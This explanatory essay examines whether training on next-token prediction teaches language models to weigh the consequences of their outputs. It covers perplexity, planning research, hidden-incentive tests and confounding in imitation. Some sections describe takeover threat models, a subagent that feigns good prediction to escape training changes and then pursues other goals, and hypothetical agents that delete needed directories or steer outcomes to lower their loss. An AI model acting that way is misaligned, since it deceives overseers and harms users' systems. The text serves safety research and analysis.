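Some of these benchmarks bear on consequences. In HellaSwag, a model reads a description of an event and picks the most plausible continuation. Its correlation with loss was weaker than most, at −0.88, partly because the models already averaged more than 80%. The coding benchmarks are more informative, because a program passes only if it does the right thing when it runs. Their correlations with loss were between −0.9 and −1, so models with lower loss on code had also learned more about what code does, at least for the short, familiar kinds of problem in these benchmarks.

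However, Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when the text didn't match the ability, such as when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics results, because these models had probably seen some of the test questions in training and did better than their loss predicted. Larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, so a strong correlation doesn't prove that an ability comes from whatever lowered the loss.

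Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, removed some of these differences by training more than 30 models. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) but shared the same data, tokeniser and basic design. A small model trained for a long time did as well on 12 tasks as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal, so loss is a very good guide to task performance within such a family.

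Scores did not always improve gradually as loss fell. On four harder benchmarks, including exam questions and maths word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores started to rise. The 2.2 figure applies only to this data and tokeniser. Two models with losses of 2.5 and 2.3 would therefore have different perplexities but both score at chance on these benchmarks, and nobody could have predicted from the scores at losses above 2.2 that an improvement was near.

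Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) had earlier shown, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, that models with equal loss can differ in ability. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Their models predicted a missing word rather than the next one, but the loss works the same way. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features to identify a hidden grammatical category.

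With ordinary training, a network reached a loss of 3.204, and the classifier was right 89.9% of the time. Another network, trained to keep its loss low but be bad at such tasks, reached a loss of 3.206, and the classifier was right 83.1% of the time. A lookup table containing the correct probabilities had the lowest possible loss, but a classifier that used its output was right only 71.2% of the time.

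The lookup table predicts perfectly without the internal features that make a network useful for other tasks. Here, an ordinary network's features were more useful than even the true probabilities. The theorem by Saunshi and colleagues doesn't explain this advantage, because it concerns only a model's probabilities.

The two sets of results are compatible. Du and colleagues trained all their models in the ordinary way, while Liu and colleagues included a network built to do badly and a table that nobody could construct for real text. But ordinary training also led to differences in Liu and colleagues' artificial setting. Further training improved the features even after the loss had stopped falling, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

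### Damage that the average misses

Developers often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, either by storing its parameters less precisely or by removing some of them. They commonly use perplexity to check whether this damaged the model. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested the results on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the six versions correctly for classification, such as judging whether a sentence about a company is positive.

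On questions that mostly involved calculations or reading tables, lower perplexity did not always mean higher accuracy. The version of the model compressed with GPTQ had a perplexity of 7.49 and an average accuracy of 57.2%. The version compressed with AWQ had a worse perplexity of 7.62 but an accuracy of 61.0%, close to the original model's 62.7%. That difference in accuracy would matter to a bank. However, GPTQ was the only version out of order, and the two versions with by far the worst perplexities were also the least accurate on these questions, so perplexity was still useful for detecting severe damage.

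Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked small models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences, before and after heavy compression. Compression raised Granite-4.0-H-1B's perplexity by 47.6% and cut its correct definitions by 43.6%. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity by almost as much, 44.7%, but cut its correct definitions by only 3.6%.

The damaged Granite model still used the words fluently. Before compression, it correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Afterwards, it no longer identified "dirge" as an English word, but when asked to use the word, it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A model could similarly keep producing a command after losing the ability to explain what the command does.

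Singh and colleagues still found that compressed models with larger rises in perplexity tended to lose more definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across nine models. But they could not work out from perplexity how many definitions a particular model had lost. Two versions of Qwen2.5 with the same tokeniser had nearly identical perplexities, 15.4 and 15.3. The first, a larger model after compression, defined 47% of the words, while the second, a smaller uncompressed model, defined 68%.

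Perplexity also doesn't always reflect factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an older model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They trained some versions with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much the model can learn from any single document. The models then wrote their own articles, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the real article.

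On AI topics, the checker found support for 37.7% of the ordinary version's claims, 33.8% of the moderately private version's and 31.6% of the strictly private version's. The differences on science topics were smaller. Yet the private versions often had lower perplexity. Asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Google DeepMind built to design algorithms, the private versions described a video game with two types of enemies. The perplexities appear to be those of the articles the models wrote, so they reflect how predictable the wording was. This makes the study weaker evidence about perplexity on other people's text, but it shows that a model can assign high probability to its own false statements.

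### When a model has several attempts

An average can also hide near-total failure on a minority of problems. Suppose a test contains ten equally common kinds of problem, each with one correct answer. Model C gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 on every kind, for an average loss of 1.61. Model D gives it 0.99 on nine kinds and 0.00001 on the tenth, for an average loss of 1.16. With one attempt per problem, model D solves 89% and model C only 20%. If each model gets 20 attempts and a program picks out any correct answer, model C solves almost 99% and model D only 90%, because model D almost never solves the tenth kind.

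This matters for post-training, because training by reward can reinforce only the good responses that a model sometimes produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of such gaps. Let $p$ be the distribution that produced the training data, $q$ the model's distribution, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a whole response. The coverage profile for $N$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

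This measure is the share of responses that the model considers at least $N$ times less likely than they are, so lower is better. If the data always contain the correct answer, the value at $N = 20$ is 0 for model C and 0.1 for model D. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when a program draws about $N$ responses and keeps the best.

A low enough loss guarantees good coverage. If $D$ is the model's average excess loss over a whole response (the divergence between $p$ and $q$), then for $N$ of at least 3

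$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D}{\ln N - 1}$$

But $D$ adds up over all the tokens of a response. With 1,000 tokens and an excess loss of 0.01 per token, $D$ is 10. The bound for 1,000 attempts is then about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because a share cannot exceed 1. A model can therefore have a perplexity within 1% of the best possible and still have bad coverage of long responses.

In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, the divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Versions of the model with lower loss could even do worse when given many attempts. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues is more favourable to next-token prediction. It shows that training on log loss also tends to improve coverage. Coverage can, by the same theorem, become good while the excess loss over a whole response is still large, so a model with a poor loss may still be good.

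Suppose something happens once in 1,000 cases and never appears in a training set of 500. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so the model's expected log loss is infinite, although its prediction fails in only one case in 1,000. But if that case is an irreversible deletion, the heavy penalty is justified, and the failure would hardly change the model's score on a benchmark that counts correct answers.

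### Ability without low perplexity

People understand the consequences of many of their actions, but *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* found that they predict text worse than GPT-2-large. In the first of its two experiments, Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people read passages and guess the next token, more than 18,000 times in all. They were right 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 49% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than almost every participant.

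Measuring a person's perplexity is harder, since nobody can state a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens. In the second experiment, participants instead saw two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a language model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity from these answers and compared it with the models'.

This estimate is indirect, and people may be bad at expressing very high or low probabilities. They also had little practice, while the models had trained on billions of tokens. But these objections only explain why people scored badly, and their scores had little to do with how well they understood what they were reading.

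Overall perplexity can also exaggerate how far a model falls short of people. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examined models that generate speech and found that other measures agreed more closely with listeners' ratings than perplexity did. The gap between the best model and the human reference level was much smaller by those measures.

Post-training can make a language model more useful while raising its perplexity on ordinary text. Suppose people give four answers to a question equally often, and only one is correct. A base model that gives each answer a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 on the human answers, which is the lowest possible, and is right 25% of the time. If reward training raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.97 and lowers each of the others to 0.01, the model is right 97% of the time, but its perplexity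 on the human answers rises to about 32.

Further training by imitation can have a similar effect if the examples differ from ordinary text. Huang and colleagues tested only base models because, they note, a model trained this way predicts responses to queries and is no longer a general predictor of arbitrary text. A high perplexity on web pages therefore does not show that an assistant is less capable than its base model.

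The base model's loss may still help predict how good the assistant will be. Huang and colleagues mention early evidence that LLaMA models with lower loss are better at mathematics after further training. But Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which models that were better at predicting the next token were not reliably better starting points for post-training.

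## Does pre-training give a model any reason to consider what its own outputs cause?

In pre-training, as in measuring perplexity, the text is complete before the model makes its first prediction. Suppose a training record contains an administrator's `ls` command, which lists a directory, and the model gives a higher probability to `rm`, which deletes files. No files are deleted, the loss rises a little, the algorithm adjusts the parameters, and the next line to predict is still the listing that `ls` produced. Pre-training is consequence-blind because the model's outputs have no effect on the data that determine its score. The model receives no feedback on what its own command would have done, which is part of why Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models learn what will happen.

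Suppose administrators delete a directory half the time and list it half the time. A deletion prints nothing, so predicting its output adds no loss, but the file names in a listing add 5 bits even for the best predictor. A model that gives each command a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on the command and an average of 2.5 bits on the output, for a total of 3.5 bits.

If the model raises the probability of deletion to 0.9, half of the records still contain listings, so the loss on what follows the command stays at 2.5 bits. The loss on the command rises to 1.74 bits, which brings the total from 3.5 bits to 4.24. But if a machine ran the model's commands and the developers scored the model on the resulting records, only a tenth of them would contain listings. The total loss would then fall from 3.5 bits to about 0.97, and the model would have improved its score by deleting things.

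The same point holds in general. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta, w)$ for its loss on a text $w$. If the distribution of texts $p_\theta$ depended on the model, the gradient, which tells the algorithm how to adjust the parameters, would have two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}[\ell(\theta, w)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, w)]}_{\text{predict the text better}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta, w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)]}_{\text{make the text easier to predict}}$$

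In pre-training the texts do not depend on $\theta$, so the second term is zero.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People often call next-token prediction myopic, or short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word covers three different properties and that pre-training encourages only one of them.

A model might not think about the future at all. Pre-training works against this, as the queen sacrifice illustrated.

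Pre-training also discourages a model from devoting all its computation at each position to the next token. In a transformer, later positions can use the internal results computed at earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. When a later prediction is poor, training adjusts the earlier computations that fed into it, so the network learns to compute information it will need later. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely "is", but models already retrieve facts such as the tower's location, which only become useful several words later.

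Finally, a model might not consider what its outputs cause. Consequence-blind training encourages this, or at least never discourages it.

A comment under the essay separates the three with a toy model, which can be read as a server session. Let $x$ be the session so far, $z_1$ the administrator's next command and $z_2$ the machine's response. The model has three parts:

$$y = f(x), \qquad \hat z_1 = g_1(y), \qquad \hat z_2 = g_2(y, z_1)$$

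Here $f$ processes the session, $g_1$ predicts the command and $g_2$ predicts the response. In training, $g_2$ receives the real command $z_1$, regardless of what $g_1$ predicted. Training adjusts $f$ and $g_1$ to reduce errors on the command, and $f$ and $g_2$ to reduce errors on the response.

Suppose the response is trivial to predict when $z_1 = 0$ and very hard when $z_1 = 1$. This gives $g_1$ no reason to predict 0 more often, because doing so would not make the real command 0 more often. $g_1$ also has no reason to put hints in its output. Let $x$ be 10, $z_1$ the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and $z_2$ the eleventh, 89. If $g_2$ were too small to compute 89 without help, $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, whose final digits give the ninth number, 34, which $g_2$ could add to 55 to get 89. But $g_2$ receives a plain 55 from the training data, so the hint never reaches it and only makes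 the first prediction slightly wrong.

The shared part $f$ is different because both errors adjust it. If its capacity is limited, training will trade some accuracy on the command for a larger gain on the response. This makes $f$ more useful for later predictions, but training still doesn't reward it for influencing which command appears. That would change if training gave $g_2$ the model's own guess instead of the real command. Then adjusting $f$ to steer $g_1$ towards guesses that help $g_2$ could lower the total loss.

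### Planning a rhyme

Researchers at Anthropic found a case in which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared a rhyme before writing the line that ended in it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have matched to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line. In 25 other poems they activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in that word 70% of the time.

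Being able to read a future word from a network's internal state does not by itself show planning, because a network that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future without planning anything. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore requires an early representation of the future token that also influences the tokens leading up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish forward planning, where the representation causes the model to produce the word, from backward planning, where it also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

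Researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose the article. All five usually got "a" right where it was correct. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing its features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely.

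Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited it no better than those they would have written without the change. This is forward planning with little sign of backward planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that altering the internal state early on could change a later rhyme or the answer to a question across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on strings from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths through a graph prepared much further ahead.

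Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models had been post-trained, so their planning might not come from prediction alone. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied models trained only on prediction. They compared two explanations of why a network's earlier computations help with later tokens. The pre-caching explanation is that the network computes something only because it will be useful later. The breadcrumbs explanation is that what the network computes for the next token also happens to help with later ones.

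To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues prevented training from adjusting earlier computations to reduce later errors. A network trained with this restriction can still leave breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching. They first used an artificial task where the network usually only had to repeat the current number. Occasionally it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which was too much work for a small network to do in one step. The ordinary network learned to compute the function for each number as it came in, even when it needed the sum only once in a hundred steps. Its error (scaled by how often the sum came up) was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the restricted network and 1.26 for one that always answers zero.

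On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with blocked training, or perplexities of about 27 and 30. A network that couldn't read anything from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier computation therefore came from breadcrumbs, although pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Google's Gemma 2, where the features that owed most to pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens further ahead.

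None of this planning requires a model to weigh the effects of its outputs. Suppose that people continue the sentence about financial records with "an accountant" 60% of the time, and with "a" and one of four other nouns 10% of the time each. A model that anticipates the nouns can correctly give "an" a probability of 0.6. The noun is certain after "an" but has 2 bits of uncertainty after "a", so a model that favoured predictable continuations would write "an" more often than people do. Training penalises that, because the author has already chosen the article. Pre-caching likewise passes information forward through the network's internal results, which training can adjust, and not through the model's own words, which training replaces with the author's.

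Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this replacement may also explain why planning is so limited. If a model fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a", it still receives "an" from the text and can then predict the noun easily. They expect more pressure to plan in training where a model has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does in some reward training.

### A planner inside the predictor

Learning to predict text could still, as a by-product, lead a model to consider what its outputs cause. Predicting a difficult text well may require choosing what to compute next. A part of the network that makes those choices could be said to have accurate prediction as its goal, and taking control of more computers might serve that goal. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in 2008.

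Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such a part, which they call a subagent, would not think of its actions as reaching the outside world. Their argument has seven steps, here in shortened form:

- A. A goal-directed subagent must have beliefs about the consequences of its actions.
- B. If two models of those consequences both fit its experience and one is much simpler, it is unlikely to take the complex one seriously.
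- C. Yudkowsky's argument assumes the subagent uses a Model M, in which its actions control a computer on Earth, but a much simpler Model N is available.
- D. Model N covers only what an action does within the computation, and nothing after the computation ends.
- E. The subagent's actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation before it ended.
- F. Model N therefore fits all of its experience.
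- G. The subagent will not understand its actions to affect the outside world.

One objection is that predicting human text requires a lot of knowledge about the Earth, and the Earth includes the computer that runs the predictor. Model M would then require nothing extra, since the subagent would need that knowledge anyway.

Cohen and Hutter answer that knowing what happens is different from knowing what would happen if one acted otherwise. A complete history of a computer might record that a memory cell held a 0 at noon, but it contains only the action the subagent actually took. To choose between writing 0 and writing 1, the subagent also needs a rule that lets it put either value into that cell and work out the rest. Model M therefore needs something Model N doesn't, a rule connecting "my action" to one particular cell in one particular machine.

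This seems right about the incentive, since in pre-training a subagent that knew about its effects on the world would predict no better than one that didn't. But knowledge that doesn't improve prediction can still be easy to acquire. Much recent text describes language models, the computers they run on and what people do with their outputs. A network that has learned all this to predict such text might need to learn little more to arrive at Model M. Premise B is about which model is simpler, and nobody has measured that inside a real network.

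Some researchers worry about a subagent that predicts well only so that training doesn't change it, then pursues some other goal once people use the model. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a subagent would last. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and a component that always answers "yes" could do the same. Further training should therefore gradually remove the subagent. They admit the argument is not conclusive, since the subagent and the imitating part might share parameters.

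### When outputs come back as inputs

Premise E fits pre-training well, but people also use models in loops. The agent on the server writes a command, a machine runs it, and the result appears in the text the model uses to predict its next command. Premise E still holds if each predicted token counts as a separate computation, because the command runs only after the model has finished predicting it. But if the whole session counts as one computation, the premise is false, because after fifty commands the input contains many of the model's own outputs, each followed by what it did to the disk.

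Even so, a model can continue the session well without treating those commands as its own, because their effects don't depend on who typed them. Similarly, the user's last message in a long conversation depends on the assistant's previous answer, but a model can predict that dependence just as it would for two strangers on a forum. The model's parameters also normally stay fixed during use, so a session can contain evidence of the model's influence without training the model to exploit it.

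*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when the training data includes text written by AI. Strictly, the blindness remains, because an earlier model's text is as fixed as a person's by the time a new model trains on it. But if the new model resembles the earlier one, it is predicting something very like itself. Published records of AI agents also show what happened when a model's outputs reached a real machine. Cohen and Hutter count this link to the world as extra complexity in Model M.

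The essay adds that larger models often detect that they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from anything in the training data. Several commenters doubted this and asked for a demonstration that others could reproduce with a base model. One commenter reported seeing this in a larger model but was not allowed to share its outputs.

When people act on a model's predictions, some predictions can make themselves true. Suppose a bank's customers read a model's forecasts. They stay calm if it publishes a 2% chance of a bank run, which makes 2% correct, and panic if it publishes 95%, which makes 95% correct. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, but the average log loss is 0.14 bits for the first and 0.29 bits for the second. A model that used its influence to lower its loss would therefore publish 2%. If the self-fulfilling forecasts were instead 5% and 98%, it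 would publish 98% and cause a panic. A consequence-blind model ignores its influence. Its forecasts may then turn out wrong, as the essay concedes, but it has no reason to push customers towards whichever outcome is easier to predict.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* bases an account of agency on predictions that affect their own outcomes. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads the predictor to grab the glass. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because the predictor's actions don't affect it. According to the essay, tools and post-training turn language models into predictors of this kind, since their outputs now change the world they are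 predicting.

That fairly describes an agent. When a model in control of a server writes that it will delete `old_exports`, the prediction comes true because the model made it. However, the theory's author acknowledges that it does not yet have a complete mathematical form, and it relies on what happens after pre-training. Pre-training on fixed text does not favour one self-fulfilling prediction over another.

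### A game against one's past self

Experiments can test whether a learner ignores its effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (HI-ADS), designed two tests in which a learner can improve its score either by doing the intended task or by changing the data it will meet next. The incentive to change the data is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. The learners in these tests were tiny programs, not language models.

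In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if its second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A learner that accepts a worse score now for a better one later fails the test.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

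| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating yields 0 per round, and always defecting yields −0.5. The learners were set up to maximise only the current reward, so one that ignores how its choice affects the next round should defect.

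Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, large populations often failed, although each learner was still optimising only its current score. Learners that happened to improve their own future had better scores when the algorithm chose which to copy.

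One learner failed without any such selection. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, and it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which pays 0, and defected after defecting, which pays −0.5. Its estimates for the two moves stayed close together, and it kept cooperating as if it valued future reward, although it had no representation of the future.

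Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This removed most of the failures in the two tests but did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training sped up the change in users' interests.

A language model's development can select for the consequences of its outputs even when its training loss does not depend on them. If a company releases several versions and keeps the one whose users return most often, it selects for effects on users, even if it trained each version only to predict fixed text.

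In November 2023, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposed applying the game to language models but reported no results. The game was designed to evaluate ways of learning, while a pre-trained model has already finished learning, so the tester has to specify what it should maximise. The tester could do this in a prompt, though the result might depend on the wording, or could train the model further on the game, rewarding only the current move. The proposal would treat cooperation after such training as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

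A language model might cooperate because its training data describes many people cooperating. A commenter saw this as a central obstacle, and the suggested remedy was to use situations unlike anything in that data, perhaps in an invented language. A capable model might also recognise the game, since the paper describing it is probably in its training data.

### Characters who weigh outcomes

Pre-training ignores the consequences of a model's outputs, but this may matter less in practice than it seems to. The main reason is that people in the training texts often weigh outcomes, and a good predictor has to continue those texts. A model that imitates a careful administrator will write as if it had a stake in whether a billing run succeeds, even though it has none.

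Imitating such a person is one route from prediction to goal-directed behaviour. Another is to have the model supply the action that led to a desired result, by completing a sentence such as "At 8 pm the disk had 40 gigabytes free, because at 7 pm the administrator". An outside program can also get the model's forecasts of what a hundred commands would do, and then run the command with the best predicted result. In that case the model only has to forecast well, because the program chooses the command.

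In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, apply the idea of characters to today's assistants. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and preferences about the future belong to that character. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. At one extreme, which they call the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation and all the goals belong to the characters. At the other, the shoggoth view (named after a fictional monster), the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. Between these extremes, the network might have a simple mechanism for switching characters, for example to whichever one keeps the user talking.

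One experiment comes close to testing whether a model's predictions depend on their consequences. A user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means a probability problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Heads and tails should be about equally likely, but the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The bias towards the preferred task persisted across 50 combinations of tasks, including those where the preferred task was assigned to tails. The base model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

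The base model predicted the coin's odds, while the finished model's prediction depended on what the result would lead to. This fits the idea that pre-training leaves a model indifferent to such effects and post-training can change that. But the test is weak for the base model because, without an Assistant to simulate, it may have had no preference between the tasks. It would then give 50% whether or not it took consequences into account. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the finished model's bias belongs to the network itself or is a trait of the Assistant that also affects how the model predicts the user's text.

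Yudkowsky sees a danger in simulated planners. He argued in 2023 that if a model can simulate a person working out how to achieve a goal, the ability to do so exists somewhere inside the model. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the model would use the ability for any purpose of its own. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. To imitate a manager who wants computers built, the routine might plan a series of emails and payments. The model then uses the plan to predict what the manager will write, and nobody sends the emails. For the routine itself to act on the world, its list of actions would have to consist of writing values into the memory of the computer it runs on, and imitating a manager never requires that.

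The reply is weaker once the model has an email account. The predicted text is then the action, because software sends the emails whether or not any part of the model represents them as its own. Cohen and Hutter would still expect the result to resemble what a person would do. Since no person has ever gained control over all of humanity, they think a good imitator wouldn't either. But their conclusion is about human extinction, so a good imitator could still make any mistake that people make, such as deleting a directory that a billing run needs.

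## What goes wrong when a predictor acts on its own predictions?

An imitator can also make mistakes that none of the people it imitates would make. Suppose half of the old directories on a company's servers are still in use. Before deleting one, the administrators ask around the office, and they go ahead only if nobody needs it. The terminal logs record the deletions but not these conversations. A model trained on the logs learns, correctly, that no job fails after an administrator deletes a directory. But if the model picks an old directory and deletes it without asking anyone, a job fails half the time.

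From the logs, the model learns $P(\text{failure} \mid \text{delete})$, the probability of a failure given that somebody deleted the directory. To act well, it would need $P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{delete}))$, the probability of a failure if it deletes the directory itself. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets an action directly, regardless of the usual reasons for taking it. Here the first probability is 0 and the second is 1/2. They differ because the logs don't record whether anyone needs the directory, which affects both the administrators' decision and the outcome. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder.

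### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model trains on records of the game. Each record has two tokens, one for the box opened and one for its contents, so nothing before the first token shows where the prize is.

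The best possible predictor without the demonstrator's knowledge gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once it has read which box the demonstrator opened, it gives the prize a probability of 1. Its loss is 1 bit on the first token and 0 bits on the second, so its perplexity is $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41.

Now the model plays the game itself, picking a box according to its own probabilities. It still gives the prize a probability of 1, but half the time it finds the frog. With $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $a$ for the box opened, the two probabilities are

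$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Only the last factor differs. The demonstrator's opening of box 1 reveals where the prize is, but the model's random pick reveals nothing, so each arrangement still has a probability of 1/2. The model's perplexity is optimal, but it wrongly predicts the result of its own action.

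More records of the same kind would not help. In another version of the game, the host could secretly put the prize into whichever box the player chooses. The records would look the same, with a random box and then the prize, so each model would have the same perplexity on the records from both versions. But in the new version a random pick always wins. As Ortega and colleagues point out, calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, and the records alone don't show that.

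A language model is trained on more than these records. If its training data also includes the rules of the game, it may well answer, when asked, that a random pick wins half the time. But when it continues a record in the demonstrator's style, predicting the prize still gives the lowest loss.

### A choice taken as evidence

In a longer game, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. A demonstrator who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator has a perfect model of the payout rates and the demonstrator's behavior but isn't told which machine is best.

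Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The demonstrator is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best machine as when another one is. A loss on machine 3 is three times as likely when it is not the best. If the imitator treats its own choice as if the demonstrator had made it, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6 for the choice and divides them by 3 for the loss. The odds double, so the imitator becomes more likely to play machine 3 again even though it lost.

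Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds. In two of them, this imitator settled on a wrong machine, an error they call self-delusion. In three other runs, the imitator treated its choices as interventions, which removes the factor of 6, so a loss counted against the machine. It tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run.

In ordinary text, the hidden fact can be anything the author knows but doesn't write down. A reader can reasonably take "Nobody uses this directory" as a sign that the author has checked. If a language model sampled that sentence from its probabilities, nobody has checked, but a good predictor of human text continues as if somebody had. The effect is small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden fact. For example, an agent with the list of scheduled jobs in its session has much better evidence about the directory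 than its own earlier remark.

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose training the learner on its own actions. The learner picks an action, which becomes part of its history. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done, and the learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. Ordinary log loss trains the learner to forecast what the environment does next. In the two-box game, half of the learner's own picks now lead to a frog, so it learns to give the prize a probability of 1/2.

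Either party in a conversation might write any given token, so a model has to learn what each token implies when someone else wrote it and when the model did. With three tokens that can each take two values, the model has to learn 64 possible histories instead of 8, because each token could also have either of two authors.

Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert. If the learner picks box 2 where the recorded demonstrator opened box 1, the record doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a record in which the demonstrator opened box 2 doesn't help, because in that record the prize was in box 2. Even a collection of every possible sequence would have this flaw. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from demonstrations with unknown confounders as an open problem.

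### Asking for a good outcome

The problem also remains if we specify the desired result and have the model fill in the action that led to it. In the two-box game, every record ends with the prize, so specifying that ending adds no information.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a further difficulty, which it calls predictor-policy incoherence. It can arise when the data contain a few excellent players and many poor ones. Suppose 1% of the players who reach a certain chess position are masters, who always sacrifice the queen and then win 90% of the time. The rest are beginners. A tenth of the beginners also sacrifice the queen, but they don't know the follow-up and win only 10% of those games. Beginners who play quieter moves win half the time.

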